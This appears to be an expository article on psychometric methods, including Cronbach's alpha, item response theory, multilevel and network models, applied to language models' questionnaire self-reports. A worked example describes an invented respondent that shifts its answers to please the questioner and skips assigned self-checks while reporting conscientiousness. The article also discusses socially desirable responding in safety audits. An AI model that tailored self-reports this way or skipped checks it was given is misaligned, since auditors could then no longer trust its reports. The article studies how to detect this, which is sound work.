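# Multilevel and network item response models as a check on AI self-reports

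## Questionnaires, latent traits and language models as respondents

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological traits that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. Its most familiar instrument is the questionnaire, in which a person answers many short questions about themselves and a statistical model turns the answers into a score. In recent years researchers have begun giving the same questionnaires to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Given the statement "Am the life of the party" and a five-point scale, a language model returns a number, and fifty such numbers make a personality profile. These answers are self-reports, in which a respondent describes its own traits, attitudes or likely behaviour. Readers often take them as evidence of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way that persist across situations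 and wordings.

Researchers might test that interpretation by applying two kinds of statistical model to the answers. Multilevel item response models divide the variation in answers among its sources, such as the wording of the prompt or the language model that replies. Network models show which answers remain associated after accounting for all the others. Both kinds of model build on older, simpler methods.

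Such a test would have practical uses. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) notes that questionnaires are already used to audit language models for safety, bias and consistency of persona. If a safety assessor asks a language model whether it would deceive a user, the answer is useful only if it helps predict what the model would do. Some developers also publish specifications of the character they intend a model to have. A questionnaire is an easy way to compare the model with its specification, though the model might have learned to recite the description without acting on it. The test also matters for AI welfare, since anyone who wonders whether an AI system has interests of its own would want to know whether "I feel content" reports anything. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with a team modelling consciousness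 in artificial systems, warns that the familiar chat window encourages people to understand these systems roughly as they understand human conversation partners.

### From answers to a score

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of personality items, which are individual questions or statements. Its 50-item sample questionnaire has ten items for each of five broad traits, known as the "Big Five". Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, using five options from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Psychologists call this kind of ordered set of options a Likert scale.

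"Am the life of the party" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion because agreement indicates more of the trait. "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less of it. The IPIP scoring rule assigns the five options 1 to 5 points on a forward-keyed item and 5 to 1 on a reverse-keyed one. Someone who answers "Moderately Accurate" to the first item and "Very Inaccurate" to the second scores 4 + 5 = 9 out of 10. Ten items give a total between 10 and 50.

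The extraversion scale has five items scored forward and five scored in reverse, so people who agree with everything don't get a high total. A respondent who ticks "Very Accurate" for every item gets 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, the exact midpoint. A moderately sociable person can get the same total. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to look at the separate answers, where the first respondent has agreed with both "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Have little to say".

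IPIP suggests mixing the traits and alternating the keying so that people attend to each item's content. It also tells users that item order and the number of response options have little effect on the results. This advice comes from experience with human respondents.

### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

A score is of little use if the same test would have given a different one an hour later. Classical test theory, the older of the two main frameworks in psychometrics, treats every observed score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average a person would obtain over many independent repetitions of the same test. Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's observed scores that comes from differences in its members' true scores.

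Since researchers usually have only one sitting per person, they estimate reliability from how the items vary together. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\times\frac{\sum_{j\neq k}\sigma_{jk}}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Here *J* is the number of items, σ_jk is the covariance between the scored answers to items *j* and *k*, and σ_X² is the variance of the total score. The sum includes every pair of different items twice, once in each order. *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (Cronbach, 1951) showed that alpha equals the average result of comparing two halves of the test, taken over every possible way of splitting it.

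Alpha rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can have a fairly high alpha even when its items are rather loosely related. A ten-item extraversion scale from IPIP, with half its items reverse-keyed, has an alpha of .82. If all ten items had the same variance, an average correlation of only about .31 between them would produce that value.

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) argue in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* that a high alpha does not prove that a questionnaire measures one thing, though people often read it that way. Alpha depends on the average covariance between items, not on how the covariances are distributed, so a test of one trait and a test of several can have the same alpha. On their account, alpha is a lower bound on reliability. It describes a group, not a single respondent. If every respondent gives identical answers, the total score has no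 variance and alpha is undefined, which is a real risk when the "group" consists of repeated runs of one language model.

### Latent traits and item response theory

Item response theory, the newer framework, models individual answers rather than total scores. It assumes that each respondent has a position on a latent trait, an unobserved quantity written θ (theta), and gives the probability of each answer as a function of θ and the item's properties.

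The main assumption is local independence, which means that answers to different items are unrelated once θ is known. Suppose half of a group is outgoing and half is quiet. Outgoing people agree with "Start conversations" 80% of the time, and quiet people 20% of the time. The figures are the same for "Feel comfortable around people". Across the whole group, 34% agree with both items, compared with the 25% expected if the answers were unrelated. Among outgoing people alone, 64% agree with both, which is 80% of 80%, so the trait accounts for the whole association. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes the general task as finding latent variables that make the observed answers independent in this way.

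Real answers can break the assumption. *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models' ability to recover item parameters* (Alarcon, Lee and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of a person who responds in a fixed pattern regardless of the items' content. That person's answers remain related even after accounting for the trait.

The simplest formula, due to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, covers items with two possible answers:

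$$P(Y_{pi}=1)=\frac{\exp(\theta_p-b_i)}{1+\exp(\theta_p-b_i)}$$

The left side is the probability that respondent *p* agrees with item *i*. On the right, θ_p is the respondent's trait level and b_i is the item's "difficulty", a term from school exams. In a personality questionnaire, difficulty is the trait level at which a respondent has an even chance of agreeing. Some texts reverse the sign. For example, *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (Bürkner, 2019) adds an "easiness" where Rasch's usual form subtracts a difficulty, which is equivalent.

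The two-parameter formula lets some items separate respondents more sharply than others:

$$P(Y_{pi}=1)=\frac{\exp\left(a_i(\theta_p-b_i)\right)}{1+\exp\left(a_i(\theta_p-b_i)\right)}$$

The new symbol a_i is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability of agreement rises with θ. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group. For a respondent one standard deviation above the mean (θ = 1) and an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, the exponent is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the probability of agreement is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73. A reverse-keyed item can enter the same formula with a negative discrimination. Changing a_i to −2 in this example lowers the probability of agreement to about 0.27.

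Likert answers have more than two options, so researchers often use the graded response model, which works with the probability of choosing a given option or a higher one:

$$P(Y_{pi}\geq k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(a_i\theta_p-\kappa_{i,k-1})\right)}$$

Here *k* is the option, numbered from 2 upwards, and each κ (kappa) is a threshold between neighbouring options, so a five-point item has four thresholds in rising order. The probability of choosing a particular option is the probability of answering at or above it minus the probability of answering above it. For the same respondent and the same discrimination of 2, if the third threshold is 1 and the fourth is 3, the probability of answering 4 or above is 0.73 and the probability of answering 5 is 0.27, so the probability of answering exactly 4 is 0.46.

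Item response theory has the practical advantage that it can compare items even when some respondents haven't answered all of them. However, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) note in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* that it also tends to need larger samples. These are harder to get when the respondents are language models, because there are fewer distinct models than people.

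### What changes when a language model answers

A 0.73 probability of agreement at a given trait level can mean that each person at that level would agree 73% of the time if asked repeatedly, or that 73% of people at that level always agree and 27% never do. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that data from a single sitting cannot distinguish these readings in people. The test would require independent repetitions, but people remember, get tired and grow used to the procedure.

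Psychometricians have long used a thought experiment to get around the gap, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) discuss in *Functional Thought Experiments*. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, "washes his brain", asks again, and repeats this until the proportion of favourable answers stabilises. That proportion is Mr. Brown's probability of a favourable answer. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed the thought experiment in 1959, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick adopted it in their standard textbook of test theory.

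Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times without earlier answers affecting later ones. Each new conversation starts without the previous one, provided any memory feature is off, and the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds) don't change. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave 344 items to 25 language models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, and repeated each item 30 times, for a total of 10,320 answers per model. Researchers who can run the model themselves may not need to repeat items, because they can read the probability of each answer option directly. Säuberli and colleagues did this with 18 open-weight language models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

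Repetition is a real gain, but its results need careful interpretation. How much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting researchers use to make the choice of words more or less random. A language model that always returns its most probable option will look perfectly stable, even if another option was almost as probable. Repetition also adds no respondents, so 258,000 answers from 25 language models are still a sample of only 25 respondents.

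Researchers can also control how the items are presented. If a language model receives the whole questionnaire at once and answers in order, its earlier answers are part of the text from which it produces the later ones, and the answers may agree for that reason alone. Separate conversations prevent this. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) asked each target item in a separate call. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for Lithuanian survey respondents, listed the items in their published order in its usual prompt and imitated a series of short pages in a variant. The variant would have needed twelve times as many calls, so the study tried it on 30 simulated respondents instead of the full 100. The study also put the same questions in English to identical personas, a rewording that few human samples would allow. Multilevel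 models can estimate how much of the variation comes from prompts and how much from runs.

### Who is the respondent?

It is hard to say whose answers a language model gives when it fills in a questionnaire, whereas a person's answers are their own and make one row of data.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out several of philosophers' candidates for the individual. It might be the language model itself, but one of the philosopher David Chalmers's objections is that a language model, unlike its instances, does not change during a conversation. It might be a particular piece of hardware running the model, or a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues through a conversation even when the service switches between models partway. The paper leans towards the virtual instance. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher,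 regards the character that seems to persist through a conversation as an illusion. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* argues that something spread over many machines can still be one thing, comparing it to an online shopping cart, which is real enough although no single computer holds it. The word "I" in an answer does not settle which candidate is right, since *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes five things it could refer to: the weights, an instance, a family of language models, a goal or a set of preferences.

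An auditor has to decide what each row of data stands for. Okada and colleagues treat the persona as the respondent. They wrote 50 synthetic characters with known Big Five profiles and told each language model to answer as each character. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* also uses personas, but builds them from 272 real people's answers to another questionnaire, one persona per person. One prompt in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) instead tells the language model to answer "as the current AI model", without role-play, and to write N/A where an item has no stable AI analogue. "Leave my belongings around" is probably such an item. Säuberli and colleagues interpret the same probabilities as the spread of answers in a sample of test takers for one analysis and as the behaviour of one average test taker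 for another.

The choice of respondent changes what the statistics mean. Alpha computed over 50 personas shows whether the answers follow the character descriptions consistently. Over 25 language models, it reflects differences between those systems, and over 30 runs of one language model with an unchanged prompt, it reflects only random variation. A high alpha from the personas would be weak evidence about the language model's own dispositions, if it has any.

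### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of whether a language model's self-reports are "consistent" or "reliable" tend to run together several properties that call for different tests.

Answers are internally consistent when they agree with one another, as when a respondent who claims to start conversations also denies having little to say. Answers can also be stable, staying the same when someone asks again in a new conversation or in other words. They can have either property without the other. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Each number would be much the same on a second measurement, but the three are almost unrelated.

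Answers may also match behaviour, but we can establish that only by observing what the respondent does, not by collecting more self-reports. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open-source language models with the probabilities that the same models gave to value-laden replies to everyday requests.

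Finally, a respondent may answer without regard to the questioner's approval, or it may choose answers that make it look good. The latter is called socially desirable responding, and it can come from training or habit as well as from intention. Calling it strategic tuning makes the stronger claim that the respondent adjusts its answers to what it thinks this particular questioner wants or will reward. Because that is a claim about why the respondent gave its answers, the answers alone rarely establish it.

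An invented respondent can have the first of these properties without the others. It rates four conscientiousness items from 1 to 5 in four fresh conversations. The first two items are forward-keyed and the last two are reverse-keyed. The total score can range from 4 to 20.

| What the questioner says first | "Am always prepared" | "Get chores done right away" | "Shirk my duties" | "Make a mess of things" | Total after keying |
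|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| "I admire orderly people" | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| "I admire easygoing people" | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The answers within each conversation are perfectly consistent. Yet the first two conversations, which were identical until the respondent answered, produced opposite profiles. Suppose the last two patterns recur whenever the questioner repeats the remark, so the answers follow the questioner's taste. Suppose also that the respondent, told to check its work on twenty tasks, skips the check on eleven, whichever profile it has just reported. Cronbach's alpha over the four conversations is still exactly 1, its maximum.

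## Multilevel item response theory and the layers of an AI questionnaire study

Cronbach's alpha could not detect the invented respondent's reversals, because it compares items with one another and has no term for the conversation, the wording of the prompt or the language model that replied. Multilevel item response theory adds terms for these.

### Pupils within schools

The method comes from research on schools. Pupils at one school share teachers, a neighbourhood and often a social background, so their results resemble one another. Education researchers had long allowed for this with multilevel regression, which gives each school its own effect, but they treated test scores as free of error. *Bayesian Estimation of a Multilevel IRT Model Using Gibbs Sampling* (Fox and Glas, 2001) applies the regression to the latent trait instead. One benefit is that pupils who took different tests can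 be analysed together.

The first level links the answers to the trait:

$$P(Y_{psi}=1)=\Phi(a_i\theta_{ps}-b_i)$$

Here *p* is the pupil, *s* the school and *i* the item. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has almost the same S-shaped curve as the logistic formulas in the previous section. Because b_i is not multiplied by a_i here, a pupil has a 50% chance of success at θ = b_i/a_i.

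The second level treats the trait as the outcome of a regression:

$$\theta_{ps}=\gamma+u_s+e_{ps},\qquad u_s\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad e_{ps}\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The overall mean is γ, u_s is the school's distance from that mean, and e_ps is the pupil's distance from the school's average. Researchers can add explanatory variables at either level, such as a pupil's home language or a school's average social background.

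A computer estimates both levels together. It draws plausible trait values given the answers and the current school effects, then item parameters given those traits, then school effects and variances given the traits. It repeats this cycle thousands of times. The estimates for schools therefore reflect the uncertainty about each pupil. Fox (2007), in *Multilevel IRT Modeling in Practice with the Package mlirt*, notes that this differs substantially from a regression on scores calculated beforehand when respondents have answered only a few items.

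Fox applied the method to mathematics results from 3,992 Dutch 15-year-olds in 154 schools. The variance was 0.654 between schools and 0.368 between pupils in the same school. The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that lies between groups, here 0.654/(0.654 + 0.368), or 64%. It is also the expected correlation between the traits of two pupils from the same school. After Fox added the pupils' sex, birthplace, language and social background to the model, along with each school's average background, the variance between schools fell to 0.212. Most of the variance between schools was therefore associated with differences in their intake. Statisticians have since used the same grouping in network analysis, in a multilevel latent space model of Korean schools.

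Joint estimation also produces partial pooling, in which a pupil's estimated trait level is a weighted average of the estimate from the pupil's own answers and the school's average. If the estimate from the answers alone has error variance *v*, its weight is σ²/(σ² + *v*). Suppose that estimate is 1.5, the school's average is 0.5, and *v* is 0.368, the same as σ² in the Dutch data. The two get equal weight, and the pooled estimate is 1.0. With four times as many comparable items, *v* falls to about 0.092, the weight on the answers rises to 0.8, and the pooled estimate rises to 1.3.

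Partial pooling is useful when data are scarce. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses it for a leaderboard with 54 language models and 13 scaffolds (the software through which a language model uses tools), since some combinations have few results. In an audit, partial pooling would pull the estimate for a language model with few answers towards the average of its developer's other systems. This helps if the systems are alike, but it makes the estimate worse for an exceptional system, which may be the one the auditor most needs to notice.

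### Nested and crossed layers

An AI questionnaire study has more layers than a school survey, where pupils are nested within schools. In the simplest description, repetitions are nested within prompt wordings, wordings within language models, and language models within developer families.

The layers of an AI questionnaire study are only partly nested. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other, as each pupil belongs to one school. Repetitions are nested in language models, because the third run of one language model has nothing special in common with the third run of another. Language models are likewise nested in families. Wordings would be nested in language models only if each language model received its own wordings. Usually an auditor gives the same ten instructions to all of them, so the two factors are crossed, meaning that every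 wording is used with every language model. Items are crossed with both, although paraphrases of an item are nested within that item.

A crossed design separates a wording that raises every language model's score from one that raises some scores and lowers others. For language model *m* in family *F(m)*, under wording *w* and in repetition *r*, the second level becomes:

$$\theta_{mwr}=\gamma+f_{F(m)}+u_m+v_w+(uv)_{mw}+e_{mwr}$$

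Each term after γ has its own variance, called a variance component, and each component bears differently on a claim that the answers are stable.

| Component | If it is large |
|---|---|
| Developer family, f | Related language models answer alike, so a profile may reflect shared training more than one particular system |
| Language model, u | Differences between systems persist across wordings and repetitions, as a claim of stable dispositions requires |
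| Wording, v | Everyone's score moves together; rankings survive, but a score has no meaning apart from its prompt |
| Language model × wording, (uv) | Rankings change with the prompt, so a profile holds only for the wording used |
| Repetition, e | Single answers are noisy, and averaging over more runs is a cure |

Fitting all these terms requires more than one run per wording, because the last two components cannot be separated with only one. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how benchmark scores change with the prompt, has one run per wording and therefore treats its estimate for prompts as an upper bound.

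In the earlier example, the questioner sometimes began by praising orderly or easygoing people. An auditor could code each wording by the preference it expresses and add that code to the regression as an explanatory variable. If the wording variance then fell sharply, as the variance between Dutch schools did, the answers would be tracking the questioner's preference. A large wording variance alone would not show this, because option labels or line breaks could also produce it.

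### How many wordings, how many repetitions

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, uses variance components to forecast the reliability of a study before anyone runs it. Suppose a pilot study of extraversion finds a variance of 0.20 between language models, 0.30 for wording and 0.10 for repetition. The 0.30 counts only shifts that differ between language models, since a shift common to all leaves the comparison intact. For *P* wordings with *R* repetitions of each:

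$$\text{reliability}=\frac{0.20}{0.20+\dfrac{0.30}{P}+\dfrac{0.10}{PR}}$$

Asking one wording once gives a reliability of 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. Asking it 50 times almost removes the repetition term but leaves the wording term at 0.30, so reliability reaches only 0.40. Spreading the 50 answers over ten wordings, asked five times each, gives 0.86. Asking 50 wordings once each would give 0.96.

A researcher who used one wording and checked only whether repeated runs agreed would miss all of this. The correlation between two runs would be (0.20 + 0.30)/0.60, or 0.83, because the effect of the wording is the same in both runs and counts as agreement. Lowering the temperature would raise the correlation further but leave the effect of the wording in place.

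Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the gap with simulated data in which three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English. The requests are the object of measurement, so differences between language models count as error, whereas an auditor wants to measure those differences. For a single combination of prompt and language model, median agreement between runs was .93, but generalizability was only .74 when other acceptable prompts and language models were taken into account. Using five runs instead of one raised generalizability to .78, while using four calls spread over two prompts and two language models raised it to .88.

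Kishore also built a bias into the simulation, with the language models giving longer texts higher marks than human raters did. The bias could not be detected from any of the reliability figures because every prompt and language model shared it, which made it look like a real difference between texts. In a questionnaire, a habit of agreeing with statements could be included in the 0.20 above in the same way. If some language models have the habit under all ten wordings, averaging over wordings does not remove it. The usual way to detect it is to compare forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items, and *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies that comparison to 56 language models.

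### Decompositions of real answers

The clearest evidence that language models differ in more than chance and response bias comes from ratings of words. For Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, ten open-weight language models, including Qwen3-235B, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120b, rated words on 14 scales such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality. The vocabulary ran to 107,083 words, and with five repetitions the study collected about 74.9 million ratings. Its statistical model splits each rating into parts:

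$$y_{imr}=\mu+c_i+\beta_m+\iota_{im}+\varepsilon_{imr}$$

The consensus about word *i* is c_i, and β_m is language model *m*'s directional bias, its tendency to rate everything high or low. The idiosyncrasy ι_im is what remains for that language model and that word after removing both, and ε is variation between repetitions. For example, a language model that rates all words half a point too pleasant has a directional bias of half a point. If it also rates "thunder" as more pleasant than the consensus and its bias would predict, and does so on every repetition, the extra amount is idiosyncrasy.

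On average across the scales, consensus made up 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy 16.9%. Bias and repetition made up the rest. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems. In simulated data without idiosyncrasy, its estimated share stayed below 0.033%. A language model's deviations on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other scales as from those of other language models.

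The equation has no term for prompt wording, so a quirk that appears only under one template would count as idiosyncrasy. But each scale had its own prompt, and the deviations carried over between scales, so template quirks are unlikely to explain all of the idiosyncrasy. Applying the equation to self-reports instead of words raises a harder problem. If a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, a strong trait and a habit of agreeing would both produce a high β_m, and the decomposition cannot separate them.

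In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) decomposed answers to a personality questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They had 13 small open-weight language models answer as each of five personas. For each persona, they crossed five versions of the persona text, five task instructions, five paraphrases of each item and five sets of option labels, such as 1–5 or A–E, which gave 625 prompts with the same intended meaning for each item. They read the option probabilities directly, so their design has no repetition component.

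Switching between equivalent prompts moved answers by an average of half a point to a full point on the five-point scale, depending on the language model. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option labels moved answers further than paraphrasing the item or the persona did. Schwager and colleagues also found that, for a substantial share of items, the prompt accounted for more than half of the variation that prompt and persona explained together.

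This is strong evidence against single-prompt profiles of these systems, which came from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families and had at most 14 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about other systems, because the persona signal grew with size and frontier systems are far larger. The persona descriptions may also have contained little about personality, which would make the signal look small relative to the noise.

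An auditor also cannot borrow variance components from another task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on listing uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of language model explained 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the prompt 36%, their combination 12% and repetition 11%. For the number of ideas in the same answers, the prompt explained 4% and repetition 34%. Some prompts deliberately used different strategies, such as a creative persona, so the 36% reflects more than differences in wording.

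In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examines how ignoring such components affects published margins of error. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included variation from prompts and from the language models acting as judges. Collecting more data made the problem worse. In comparisons of chatbot replies, intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of that one configuration.

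Prompt wording was not the main source of variance on every benchmark. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all prompt-related terms together accounted for 2.7% across four prompts. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. The choice of which wordings count as equivalent therefore determines a good part of the result, and auditors should make it before they see the answers.

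### Wordings that change what a score means

The variance components so far describe wordings that shift scores up or down. A wording can also change how sharply the answers separate one respondent from another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) models this with the graded response model, treating prompt variants as items. Each variant has its own discrimination and thresholds, and all variants share θ, which here is the quality of the text or image that a language model is judging. Suppose two variants both have a threshold at 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. For a good text (θ = 1) and a poor one (θ = −1), the probabilities of a score above the threshold are 0.88 and 0.12 with the first variant, and 0.62 and 0.38 with the second. Both pairs average 0.5, so an analysis of average shifts would find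 no difference between the prompts, although the second separates the texts much less sharply.

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, using each original prompt and versions of it with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They measured how much the spread of estimated quality within each score varied across versions, and treated variation under 10% as acceptable. No judge met the standards for consistency and reliability on every criterion. When the judges rated the consistency of summaries, the variation was 5% for GPT-4o and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. For image judging, the statistical model estimated quality precisely, with reliabilities between .80 and .96, but the variation ranged from 16% to 132%, so high reliability did not ensure that judges scored consistently after trivial edits to the prompt.

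An auditor could apply the idea to self-reports by letting θ stand for the language model's trait and giving each pairing of item and wording its own parameters. For 50 five-point items in ten wordings, the auditor would have to estimate 500 discriminations and 2,000 thresholds, and a study of 25 language models would supply only 25 trait values for doing so. Partial pooling makes this more manageable by drawing the parameters for different wordings of an item towards one another, but the results then depend heavily on how similar the analyst assumes the wordings are.

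### Few language models, many of them related

All these methods are limited mainly by having too few respondents. Suppose an auditor estimates a variance of 0.20 between 25 language models. Even if every trait value were known exactly and the systems were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.39. For the same variance between four developer families, it would run from 0.06 to 2.8. In Kishore's simulation, with three language models and 7,200 ratings, the interval for differences in their severity ran from 0.020 to 4.136.

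The systems are also related to one another. Developers build new language models from older ones, train them on overlapping text and use similar methods to shape their answers. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to the results of 13 language models from four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM) on game-programming tasks. Even when the statistical model had no family level, 76% of the variance in ability lay between families. Shuffling the family labels reduced this to 25%, about what chance gives for 13 systems in four groups. If twelve language models came in four families of three with an intraclass correlation of 0.76, they would provide about as much information about the average language model as 12/(1 + 2 × 0.76), or roughly five, unrelated ones.

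Linguists face the same difficulty with human languages, which resemble each other through common descent. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses a model with one component for each language family and another for each language, and the data strongly favoured it over a model that treated languages as independent. The right grouping is less obvious for language models, because models from the same developer can answer very differently. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models and placed each model on the main dimension along which their answers differed. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, on a dimension where the highest score was 8.05. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also far apart. Pooling such pairs towards a developer average would understate real differences.

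It might be better to group the language models by ancestry. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructed much of their family tree from their outputs, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. *Spanner* (2026), which infers descent from the weights, computes its margins of error by resampling whole lineages, since comparisons within a lineage are not independent. But even separate lineages can share errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 leading language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those of expert human observers. The choice of language model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting which classes learned more. Averaging over more language models in such a sample would do little to reduce the rest.

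Some analysts avoid the population question by treating the language models as fixed and drawing conclusions only about the systems they tested. Messing supports this approach, arguing that researchers choose language models on purpose and seldom want to generalise to others. This approach suits an audit, which usually concerns one named system.

A reliability coefficient suits that purpose less well because it depends on the other systems in the sample. If the auditor added some unusual language models and the variance between systems rose from 0.20 to 0.40, the reliability of one wording asked once would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, though no system had changed its answers. A standard error does not depend on which other systems are in the study. If one language model's scores have a variance of 0.30 between wordings, now including shifts that all systems share, and 0.10 between repetitions,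 a single answer has a standard error of √0.40, or 0.63. The average over ten wordings asked five times each has a standard error of √0.032, or 0.18.

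## Network models of item responses

A trait score and its standard error describe how much of a trait a respondent reports on average. Two language models can agree with different items and still get the same score. The statistical models in the previous section would treat that difference as noise, whereas researchers use network models to look for a pattern in that difference.

The word "network" covers two different methods, and Wang (2021) tries to clear up the resulting confusion in *Recent Integrations of Latent Variable Network Modeling With Psychometric Models*. In a latent space item response model, the network links respondents to the items they agree with, and the model places both on a map. In network psychometrics, the network contains only items, and a link between two items means that their answers remain associated after accounting for the answers to all the other items.

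### Respondents and items on one map

The Rasch model assumes that everyone with the same trait level has the same probability of agreeing with a given item. Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, drop that assumption. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) gives every respondent and every item a position, and lowers the probability of agreement as the distance between them grows:

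$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{pi}=1)}{P(Y_{pi}=0)}=\theta_p+\beta_i-\gamma\,d(z_p,w_i)$$

The left side is the log odds (logit) of agreement. On the right, θ_p is the respondent's trait level and β_i is the item's easiness, the opposite of its difficulty. The positions of the respondent and item are z_p and w_i, and d is the straight-line distance between them. The nonnegative weight γ sets how much distance matters.

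Suppose θ = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. For an item at distance 0.5, the log odds are 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of agreement is 0.62. For an equally easy item at distance 2.5, the log odds are −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. The Rasch model, which is the special case γ = 0, gives a probability of 0.73 for both items.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the gain with an invented mathematics test of three algebra and three geometry items, all equally difficult. Half the pupils solve only the algebra items and the other half only the geometry items. Everyone scores three out of six, so the Rasch model cannot distinguish between them. The LSIRM places each group near the items it solved. When Jeon and colleagues had 20 of 100 simulated pupils answer at random, the LSIRM placed those pupils in the middle of the map. When simulated answers followed the Rasch model exactly, it placed all respondents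 and items close to the centre.

Only distances on the map have meaning. Two items lie close together if the same respondents tend to agree with both more than trait levels and item easiness would predict. The axes do not stand for anything, as Go, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *lsirm12pl*, a paper on software for fitting the model. A respondent's position does not indicate their trait level, which is a separate number, θ.

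The orientation of the map is arbitrary. If a respondent is at (0, 0) and two items are at (0.5, 0) and (0, 2.5), a quarter turn moves the items to (0, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0), but their distances from the respondent are still 0.5 and 2.5. Every predicted probability stays the same, so no amount of data can determine the orientation. Flipping or shifting the map doesn't change the predictions either. The estimation procedure draws thousands of maps, which may face different ways, so the software has to turn, flip and shift them into line before averaging them, a step called Procrustes matching.

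Jeon and colleagues used such a map to analyse 642 people's answers to a survey on whether abortion should be legal in each of seven situations. About half said yes for situations such as a couple being unable to afford another child. At least 86% said yes for a likely defect in the baby, a serious danger to the woman's health and a pregnancy after rape. The data strongly favoured the LSIRM over the Rasch model, with γ estimated at 1.25. A few respondents lay near the first group of items and far from the second. Nine of them would allow abortion if the woman simply did not want the child but forbid it after rape.

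Few people would defend both positions, so the map had revealed answers that look incoherent. It did not show whether these respondents had misread the questions, ticked boxes carelessly or held an unusual view. Their trait scores alone would not have shown this pattern, because a total of three can come from the three situations that most people accept or from three that divide opinion.

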